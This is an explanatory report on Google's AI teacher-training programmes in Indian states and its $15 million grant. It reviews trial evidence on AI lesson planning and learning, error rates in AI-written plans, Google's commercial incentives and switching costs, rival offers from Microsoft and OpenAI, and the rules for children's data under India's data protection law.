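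The Karnataka figures allow a rough check on how much time teachers said they saved. Teachers there used to spend 45 to 90 minutes writing up a lesson plan for officials. With Shiksha Copilot most took under 15, so each plan saved them roughly 30 to 75 minutes. About 61% of users made all their plans on a single day, averaging 2.6 plans, which would save them 1.3 to 3.3 hours over a whole term. But the less active users in the survey, who are presumably much the same people, reported saving 1.5 hours every week. The plans may also have saved them other preparation work, but the gap is wide enough to suggest a good deal of guessing. Only 406 of the 1,043 teachers completed both surveys, and those who disliked the tool had less reason to reply.

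### Do the pupils learn more?

The most widely quoted gain comes from a World Bank trial in Nigeria. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues) studied after-school English sessions in which first-year senior secondary pupils used Microsoft Copilot, running on GPT-4. After six weeks, these pupils scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than the comparison group, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. On the full test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, the gain was 0.31 standard deviations. According to ICTworks, teachers opened each session with a suggested prompt, helped pupils write further prompts, and led a short discussion at the end. The Decoder reports that pupils also did better in later exams in other subjects, and cites Wharton professor Ethan Mollick's caution that the teachers' involvement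 probably mattered a great deal.

This result is encouraging for supervised tutoring but is weak evidence about Google's course. The Nigerian pupils used the AI themselves, with a teacher in the room, and had extra hours of English that the comparison group didn't get. A teacher who takes Google's course mainly learns to prepare lessons alone, and the pupils may never use Gemini.

Google has tested its own tutoring model under even closer supervision. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools, in which expert tutors read every message the model drafted for pupils on a maths platform. The tutors sent 76.4% of the messages after changing at most a character or two. Pupils who got the supervised AI did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. But the experts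 wanted to improve nearly a quarter of the messages, and a teacher in Bihar with 50 pupils and no maths degree would not have the time to do the same, and would not always have the knowledge.

Studies of AI-written lessons are closer to what the course teaches. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) cites an experiment that compared pupils taught from ChatGPT's plans with pupils taught from teachers' plans. The two groups' scores on a 25-question test didn't differ significantly. But the reported statistics imply only about 40 pupils, too few to detect even a moderate difference, so this is weak evidence that the plans were equally good.

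A more worrying result appeared in July 2026. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reported on one of the first randomised trials of AI in teaching. The researchers found that AI can undermine learning. Pupils thought the AI-assisted classes were less interesting, less enjoyable and less important, and felt less motivated. This is a single trial, and Indian classrooms may differ, but it probably deserves more weight here than the Nigerian sessions because it looks closer to what Google's course encourages.

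Even a good trial result would shrink across a whole state. Suppose one trained teacher in ten still uses Gemini regularly after a few months, and only their pupils gain, by 0.1 standard deviations. The average gain among all the trained teachers' pupils would then be 0.01 standard deviations, too small for any affordable trial to detect.

### What India's online courses have achieved

Indian states are good at getting teachers through online courses. NISHTHA, a national training programme led by NCERT, has run on DIKSHA, the government's online platform for teachers, since October 2020. In Madhya Pradesh, which has now joined Google's series, more than 90% of the intended teachers completed all 18 NISHTHA courses, according to NCERT. Officials there monitored progress closely. Uttarakhand reports that 95% of those who registered for a more recent state course completed it. Maharashtra could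 probably reach its target of four lakh trained teachers in the same way.

It is much harder to say whether the courses changed any lessons. *Assessment of National Initiatives for School Heads’ and Teachers’ Holistic Advancement (NISHTHA)* (Ramanathan, Thirumalai and colleagues, 2022) reports that 93.4% of those surveyed in Telangana thought the training at least reasonably useful. The researchers also noticed that people tended to give favourable answers whatever the question. Two of the three rounds of training took place online while schools were closed by the pandemic, so teachers couldn't use it in class for months, and the researchers were uncertain whether practice improved. They found little sign of teachers discussing teaching in the WhatsApp groups set up for that purpose.

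A randomised trial in rural Uttar Pradesh comes closest to testing a light digital course. *Using Low-Tech, Behaviorally Informed Solutions to Improve Teacher Adoption of Foundational Pedagogical Practices* (Shashidhara and Garg, 2025) followed 1,872 Grade 3 teachers. One group got a WhatsApp chatbot that provided short summaries of the government's daily lesson plans, with a morning prompt and stickers for regular use. Another got a three-minute video every fortnight showing a teaching technique. Both groups started with a 20- to 30-minute orientation, about as long as two of Google's sessions. After six months, neither group knew more about the recommended methods than the comparison group, and neither was more likely to choose them in response to classroom scenarios. The trial was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.18 standard deviations.

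The chatbot worked from menus and couldn't answer teachers' questions as Gemini can, so a more capable tool might have had better results. But many of the teachers' complaints had little to do with the chatbot's quality. In interviews for *Improving Teacher Uptake of Effective Foundational Literacy and Numeracy (FLN) Instruction* (2024), they described poor networks, paperwork, midday meals to supervise, and official lesson guides that didn't suit children at very different levels. In one of the two districts, a teachers' union also resisted the project.

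New technology can make teaching worse for a while. *Explaining the Productivity Paradox* (de Barros, 2022) reports a randomised trial in 240 government schools in Haryana. A nonprofit gave teachers in the programme tablets, televisions, 1,127 short videos in Hindi, two days of training and regular visits from staff who watched lessons and gave feedback. Within the first school year, their pupils in Grades 9 and 10 had fallen behind the comparison group by 0.16 standard deviations in maths, equivalent to an average pupil dropping to about the 44th percentile. Science scores didn't change. Observers rated the quality of teaching 0.46 standard deviations lower, and teachers spent less of each lesson teaching.

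De Barros attributes this to the difficulty of adjusting to a new way of working, which might fade with practice. The trial ended too soon to show whether it did. Google's course requires teachers to change much less, because they can plan lessons with Gemini at home and teach as before. That limits the possible harm and probably the benefit.

### What a coach adds

A coach can watch a lesson, point out what went wrong, and come back to see whether the teacher has fixed it. The best comparison of coaching with ordinary training comes from South Africa, where Cilliers, Fleisch and colleagues (2020) gave two groups of primary teachers the same lesson plans and materials. Pupils' reading improved by about 0.12 standard deviations when their teachers attended central training sessions, and by about twice as much when coaches visited their classrooms instead. In a later trial there, Cilliers and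 colleagues (2022) replaced the visits with coaching by tablet and phone. The remote coaching improved spoken English by less than half as much as coaching in person and did not improve reading in English.

The Haryana trial is a counterexample, since its teachers had coaching and their pupils still lost ground. The coaches had never taught in the state's schools, and the method they coached may not have suited the lessons. Coaching seems to make a good method work better, but it can't make up for a poor one.

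Follow-up also affects whether people use a tool at all. J-PAL's *Strengthening Implementation of Computer-assisted Learning (CAL) to Improve Student Math Outcomes* describes schools in Uttar Pradesh where only 44% of 27,309 registered pupils opened the Khan Academy maths platform at least once in a year. Internet and power cuts were partly to blame, but it was also nobody's job to make sure pupils used the platform. Researchers then tested the effect of giving someone that job. Khan Academy's *What a Randomized Control Trial in Uttar Pradesh, India, Teaches Us* reports that pupils learned significantly more where schools used the platform as intended, though Khan Academy has an interest in that conclusion as the provider. In Telangana, regular reminders and help were associated with higher completion and fewer technical problems, and 91% of those surveyed wanted support after future courses.

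Shiksha Copilot gave teachers this kind of help. They got three hours of training, and four mentors each supported about 250 of them through WhatsApp, phone calls and visits. At that ratio, Maharashtra would need 1,600 mentors for its four lakh teachers. Some might come from the people who already visit schools for the government, but they are busy too. *Evaluation of Foundational Learning Programme in Uttar Pradesh and Madhya Pradesh* reports that mentors visited more often and gave better feedback after reforms in those states, but that heavy workloads and a lack of advanced training kept them from coaching in any depth.

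### Wrong answers, awkward Kannada and lost skills

Critics worry that teachers will pass on the AI's mistakes. In the Karnataka project, subject specialists reviewed the plans before other teachers saw them, which gives an idea of how common mistakes are. The specialists edited 314 of 7,744 sections in the English plans, and about 70% of the edits were to formatting. The remaining edits, around 92, changed the substance of at most one in ten of the 965 plans. Wrong or repeated options in multiple-choice questions were a common fault, especially in maths.

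Those plans drew on the state's own textbooks, and specialists corrected them. A teacher who prompts Gemini may have neither advantage, although current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, which wrote the Karnataka plans. A teacher who works through a ten-question quiz before class would catch most wrong answers in a few minutes, which is still less time than writing the quiz would take. This works only if the teacher knows the subject. Aila helped most where teachers were new or unsure of their subject, and these teachers are also the least likely to notice an error.

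The language problem was far worse. Reviewers edited 94.4% of the sections in a sample of 26 Kannada plans, nearly always because of the wording. The software had translated too literally from English, and in one case used a word for spectacles instead of mirrors. But a small translation model produced those drafts, and current versions of Gemini probably write much better Kannada. After reviewers corrected the plans, teachers rated 81% of the Kannada ones very good, compared with 87% of the English ones. A state could check Gemini's Marathi or Odia cheaply by asking a few dozen teachers to mark up a hundred of its lesson plans. It should check each subject separately, since maths needed the most correction in Kannada.

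Teachers could also lose the ability to plan without AI. One experienced teacher in Karnataka joked that she might "stop thinking about the topics", and the EEF warns schools about tools that take over the whole task. The EEF has set up a £2.5 million research fund on how generative AI affects learning, including this kind of dependence. In the English trials, most teachers used AI for parts of a lesson or adapted what it gave them, which is somewhat reassuring. But the trials lasted only ten weeks and didn't test how well teachers planned after they stopped using it.

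In India, some of the planning work that teachers would hand to AI is just paperwork. A Karnataka teacher with 18 years' experience told Dennison and colleagues that staff submit the same written plans every year just for the records, and teach much more than the plans contain. Teachers wouldn't lose any skill by letting software write those plans. The risk is greater for new teachers, who followed the written plans more closely and have had less practice at thinking a lesson through.

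Finally, other duties may take up the time saved. Half the teachers in a British survey said AI had cut their workload, but only a third said it had cut their hours, and one in ten said it had added work (Kenney, 2026, *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*). Tes' *Teachers’ use of AI soars* (2026) also found enthusiasm fading quickly. But teachers in the ChatGPT trial often spent the time they saved on other planning or teaching, which may be better for their pupils than teachers working shorter hours.

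Indian teachers have less choice about how they spend their time. Shashidhara and Garg cite an estimate that primary teachers spend 20–25% of their working hours on duties other than teaching, and Shiksha Copilot did not reduce their data entry and reporting. In one Karnataka school, three teachers were covering seven classes. Some officials still require handwritten lesson plans, so a teacher who produces a plan with AI in 15 minutes then has to copy it out by hand. Accepting printed plans would cost the state nothing and might save those teachers more time than another training session.

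## What does Google gain, and what do firms and schools risk by relying on it?

Google earns nothing directly from the grant to The/Nudge or from the free teacher training. It probably gains goodwill from state governments and more users who are comfortable with Gemini. Both are useful to Google, which is spending $15 billion on infrastructure in India and selling AI to businesses there. Google's gain doesn't make the offers a bad deal for recipients. A school or small firm risks little by trying a free tool, but the risk grows if it stores years of work or pupils' records in it without checking the terms.

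### Grant, investment and sales

The $15 million and the $15 billion are easy to confuse, and sales are a third kind of money that flows the other way:

| Kind of money | Who pays | What Google gets |
|---|---|---|
| Grant of $15 million | Google.org pays The/Nudge | No repayment |
| Investment of $15 billion | Google pays for data centres and cables | Assets that it can earn money from |
| Sales of Gemini, Workspace and cloud services | Customers pay Google | Revenue |

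Google announced the $15 billion investment in October 2025 and plans to spend it over five years. That averages about $8 million a day, so it will match the $15 million grant in under two days. The main project is an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, a port city in Andhra Pradesh. Google's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) describes the $15 billion as infrastructure and lists Google.org's funding programmes separately.

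The investment comes to about $238 for each of the 63 million small firms, compared with 24 cents for the grant. To earn a 10% annual return from these firms alone, Google would need $24 a year from each. Most of the income will presumably come from much larger customers, but a data centre costs nearly as much to own when idle as when busy, so Google has a strong reason to want more Indians using AI.

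On 28 October 2026, less than two weeks after announcing the grant, Google held Cloud Day India in New Delhi for more than 600 business owners and executives. Preeti Lobana, Google's India head, called AI "an economic equaliser" that can give a small team the capabilities of a global company, according to Business Standard's *AI an economic equaliser, tech at its best when inclusive* (2026). She also acknowledged that many growing businesses worry about the cost. Google promoted Gemini alongside its cloud services, data tools and Workspace, which bundles email, documents and storage.

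Few of the companies at Cloud Day were tiny businesses like tea stalls. One of Google's examples in Free Press Journal's *Google Cloud Showcases AI-Powered Growth Opportunities For Indian SMBs* (2026) was Siyaram's, a clothing brand that uses AI to forecast demand for more than 40,000 products. Siyaram's sells over Rs 2,000 crore of goods a year, about four times the ceiling for a medium enterprise. Google doesn't need The/Nudge to reach customers that large, so the short gap between the grant and Cloud Day is weak evidence that the grant is marketing. The teacher training is much more clearly linked to a product, because teachers practise on Gemini.

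### How free training can build a market

A teacher who takes the course learns to plan lessons in Gemini, saves them in a Google account and uploads textbook chapters to Gemini Notebook. Colleagues ask that teacher for help and learn the same tools. If the school or state later buys AI software, its staff will tend to prefer what they know, and choosing a rival would mean retraining them and moving their files. Pupils may also get used to using Gemini, since Google has added practice tests to the app for JEE Main, a national engineering entrance exam.

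Economists call the time and money it takes to change supplier a switching cost. In *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987), Klemperer showed why companies may compete fiercely for new customers and charge them more later, once leaving has become expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a workshop would need Rs 6,000 worth of work to move its email, invoices and customer lists, and that its owner thinks two years ahead. Its current supplier can charge more than an equally good rival, without losing the workshop, by up to

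switching cost ÷ months the owner considers = Rs 6,000 ÷ 24 = Rs 250 a month.

If the rival charges Rs 200 a month, the workshop could end up paying more than twice as much as it needs to.

Google says India is already one of the top three countries for Gemini. *Google pushes India from AI demos to daily deployment* (Hsiao, 2026) describes Google's July launches for education, start-ups and large companies as parts of one strategy to bring AI into everyday use. Google Cloud also hosts the government's iGOT Karmayogi training platform, which supports more than 20 million public servants. The $4 million grant to Digital Promise that Johnson announced comes close to promotion, because the nonprofit will use it to spread Google's own course.

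Google's gain in goodwill is easier to see. At a Google event in July, Karnataka's chief minister, D.K. Shivakumar, credited the company with transforming how students learn and businesses grow, and called this "an extraordinary contribution", according to Prokerala's *Google launches new AI tools, partnerships to support India's AI ecosystem* (2026). He was speaking as a guest, three months before the October announcement, so he wasn't judging the grant or the training.

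Several facts weaken the market-building argument. A teacher who has learned to write a detailed prompt for Gemini can type the same one into ChatGPT. Only the details of Google's menus don't transfer, and another product's menus take minutes to learn. The states pay Google no fee for the training, so they would lose no fees by stopping it. Google's free 56-hour AI Research Foundations curriculum, launched in July, also teaches people to build and adapt language models themselves, which is useful well beyond Google's own products.

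The/Nudge may also choose another company's model, or change models later without shopkeepers noticing. If a million firms each asked 20 questions a month at 20 paise (a fifth of a rupee) a question, the model would cost Rs 4.8 crore a year. Doubling the price would add only Rs 48 a year for each firm. Testing a new model in every language the tool offers would probably cost more, so The/Nudge should keep a set of test questions that works with any supplier's model.

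### What happened with earlier free products

The best evidence on habit comes from web search. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), by Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, reports an experiment with 2,354 desktop users. Making Google users choose a search engine raised the share of Microsoft's Bing by only about one percentage point, so the effort of switching wasn't what kept most of them with Google. But when the researchers paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep it.

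This supports the idea that a company gains from getting people to try its product, as a free course does. The people who stayed with Bing had also come to think better of it, so they didn't stay only because leaving was hard. But a search engine stores little of a user's work, and a teacher with three years of lesson plans in one account would find it harder to leave.

By 2017 more than half of American school pupils were using Google's free education apps, Natasha Singer reported in the *New York Times*. In 2021 Google said it would end unlimited free storage for schools and universities, and from July 2022 each institution got 100 terabytes to share, which is plenty for a village school. If Maharashtra's four lakh teachers had to share one such allowance, each would get 250 megabytes, enough for thousands of typed lesson plans but very few videos.

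A closer precedent for Indian shopkeepers is a free Google tool that let small firms build a simple website from a phone. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced it in Delhi in January 2017. Google switched off the websites built with it in March 2024 and redirected visitors to the firms' Google profiles for about three months. An owner who had printed the web address on signs and carrier bags then had to pay to replace them.

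Denmark's experience suggests how hard it can be for schools to leave. In July 2022 the country's data regulator banned schools in the town of Helsingør from using Google's laptops and education software, because the municipality hadn't properly assessed the risks to pupils' data. The regulator suspended the ban within two months so the schools could keep working. In January 2024 it ordered 53 municipalities to stop passing pupils' data to Google for purposes such as developing Google's own products, and the municipalities then negotiated changes to their contract. A single school could hardly have got those changes, but Maharashtra probably could, and it would have the most bargaining power before training four lakh teachers on Gemini.

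In February 2016, India's telecoms regulator banned mobile operators from charging different prices for different websites. The ban ended Facebook's Free Basics in India, a service that gave people free access to a limited set of sites. Google's training is much less restrictive, since a teacher who takes it can still open any rival's website on the same phone.

### Free offers from Microsoft and OpenAI

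Google's rivals are also courting Indian teachers:

| Programme | Announced | Published scale | What is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Learning Accelerator | August 2025 | About 5 lakh licences for teachers and students, over six months | Access to ChatGPT |
| Microsoft Elevate for Educators | February 2026 | 20 lakh teachers by 2030 | Training in AI |
| Google's agreement with Maharashtra | June 2026 | More than 4 lakh teachers by December 2027 | Training in Gemini and Gemini Notebook |

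The numbers aren't directly comparable, because a licence gives someone access to a product but doesn't teach them to use it, and a teacher could appear in all three totals. Microsoft announced a $17.5 billion investment in India in December 2025, so it has a commercial stake similar to Google's.

This competition is probably the best protection teachers and small firms have, because a company can't charge much for something its rivals give away. But free offers often expire. OpenAI began giving Indian users a year of its ChatGPT Go plan in November 2025. Around the same time, Google and the phone company Reliance Jio started offering Jio customers 18 months of a paid Gemini plan. The first of those Gemini subscriptions will run out around the end of April 2027. How many users then pay, leave or go back to the basic version will be better evidence about dependence in India than anything from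 American schools.

### Can Bihar avoid relying on one company?

Bihar has more technology partners than most states. It has plans with Google and Microsoft. Its information technology department also signed an agreement in July with Sarvam AI, which builds models for Indian languages, as Deshbandhu's *बिहार* (2026) reported. By late October, the state had lined up 11 IT companies, including Google, to train government teachers, according to Jagran Josh's *Bihar to Partner with 11 IT Firms to Train Govt School Teachers* (2026). School principals will nominate the teachers, and the companies will train them in separate batches through a centre the state is setting up.

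Bihar can have many partners and still depend on individual companies. If Google trains one batch of teachers and Microsoft the next, each teacher still learns only one company's tools. If Bihar instead gives each company a different job, such as lesson planning for Google, office software for Microsoft and Hindi voice services for Sarvam, it will have several suppliers but none ready to replace another. The terms of the Google agreement might show which approach Bihar is taking, but Free Press Journal didn't report them.

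The state's own training centre could be the most useful part of the plan. It could have every teacher write the same worksheet with two AI assistants, compare the errors, and save the better version in a file that any program can open. This would take perhaps half an hour longer than a lesson on Gemini alone, and teachers who had done it would find changing suppliers later much less daunting.

Sarvam gives Bihar an alternative to the American companies, but a state can become dependent on an Indian supplier too, and a young company may be more likely to close or change direction. Prokerala's *Bihar govt sets target of AI training for 5 lakh students* (2026) reports that Bihar is also considering incentives for developing large AI models, which officials discussed at a meeting on 22 October. Building a competitive model is very expensive, and giving schools the ability to switch between existing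 models would be far cheaper and probably more useful to them.

Assam is relying only partly on Google to train its teachers in AI. The Sentinel's *Assam to Train 20,000 Teachers in AI Literacy with IIT Madras Partnership* (2026) describes a course from IIT Madras, a public engineering university with less reason than Google to favour one product. The university still has some ties to the industry, since OpenAI promised it $500,000 for research in 2025. The state's larger plan, which includes Google, is to train one lakh teachers, according to Amar Ujala's *स्कूलों में बदलेगा पढ़ाई का तरीका* (2026).

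### Pupils' data

Legal questions arise when a teacher pastes test results into Gemini, or when pupils use an AI assistant themselves. Pupils in Bihar can already ask questions on Vidya Saathi, a state platform that uses AI.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 treats everyone under 18 as a child. Section 9 requires organisations to get verifiable consent from a parent before processing a child's personal data. It also bans tracking, behavioural monitoring and targeted advertising aimed at children. The maximum penalty for breaking these rules is Rs 200 crore. The Act covers only digital data, so it doesn't apply to marks in a paper register until they are digitised.

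These duties don't apply yet. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) take effect in three stages, with the dates as DPDP Wiki, an online copy of the law, sets them out:

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Rules for setting up the Data Protection Board, which will handle complaints |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, companies through which people can give and withdraw consent |
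| 13 May 2027 | Most other rules, including those on parental consent, security and data breaches |

The *Insight Brief on DPDP Rules* from DSCI, an Indian industry body for data security, gives May 2027 as the start date for both parental consent and the ban on tracking and targeted advertising. Maharashtra's teacher training will therefore run for nearly a year under the old law and then about seven months under the new one. Until May 2027, rules from 2011 give special protection to details such as health records and passwords, but not to exam marks.

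Under the wording in DPDP Wiki's *Fourth Schedule*, schools will have an exemption that lets them track and monitor pupils for educational activities or for the pupils' safety. This may not cover a teacher who asks Gemini to sort a class by test score, since that may be neither tracking nor monitoring. The exemption also belongs to the school, not to its supplier. If Google handles the data only on the school's instructions, the school remains responsible for it. If Google used the data to improve its own models, it would be acting for itself and probably couldn't rely on the exemption.

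Google's privacy promises for Gemini depend on the type of account a teacher uses. For Workspace for Education accounts, which a school or state manages, Google says that it doesn't train its AI models on chats with Gemini and that human reviewers don't read them. With a personal account, Google may use chats to improve its models unless the teacher changes a setting, and reviewers may read some of them. Google can keep the reviewed chats for up to three years.

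The type of account a teacher uses could therefore matter more for pupils' privacy than anything taught in a 15-minute session. The "secure digital identities" that Maharashtra has promised its teachers would help a lot if they are education accounts. A teacher in a state without an agreement who finds the course online and follows it on a phone will probably use a personal account.

Parental consent may add less protection than the law suggests. Gaur (2026), in *Protecting children in the digital age*, argues that many parents don't know how digital platforms use data and approve requests without understanding them. He was writing in June about children's technology in general, but the point also applies to Google's programmes. Getting consent also takes time. A school with 300 pupils would need 25 hours to spend five minutes on each family, and a busy head teacher might just send home a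 form for everyone to sign. According to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026), the government issued an order this autumn clarifying the consent requirements for children, so schools should check any form they drafted before then.

Avoiding Google wouldn't by itself keep teachers' and pupils' data safe. In 2022 Human Rights Watch found that DIKSHA, the Indian government's own teaching platform, could collect pupils' precise locations and sent their device identifiers to Google. In January 2023 *WIRED* reported that an unprotected server had exposed DIKSHA's data on more than a million teachers and nearly 600,000 pupils. A state that builds its own assistant will need to secure it at least as well as a large company would.

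Enforcement is the other uncertainty. In August, *India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary, 2026) described the Board as "established in law, absent in fact", although courts were already referring people to it. In late November, *DPDP Dilemma* (Verma, 2026) still questioned whether it was ready. If the Board isn't working by May 2027, a parent whose child's marks are in a teacher's personal Gemini account will have a new legal right but may have nobody to enforce it.
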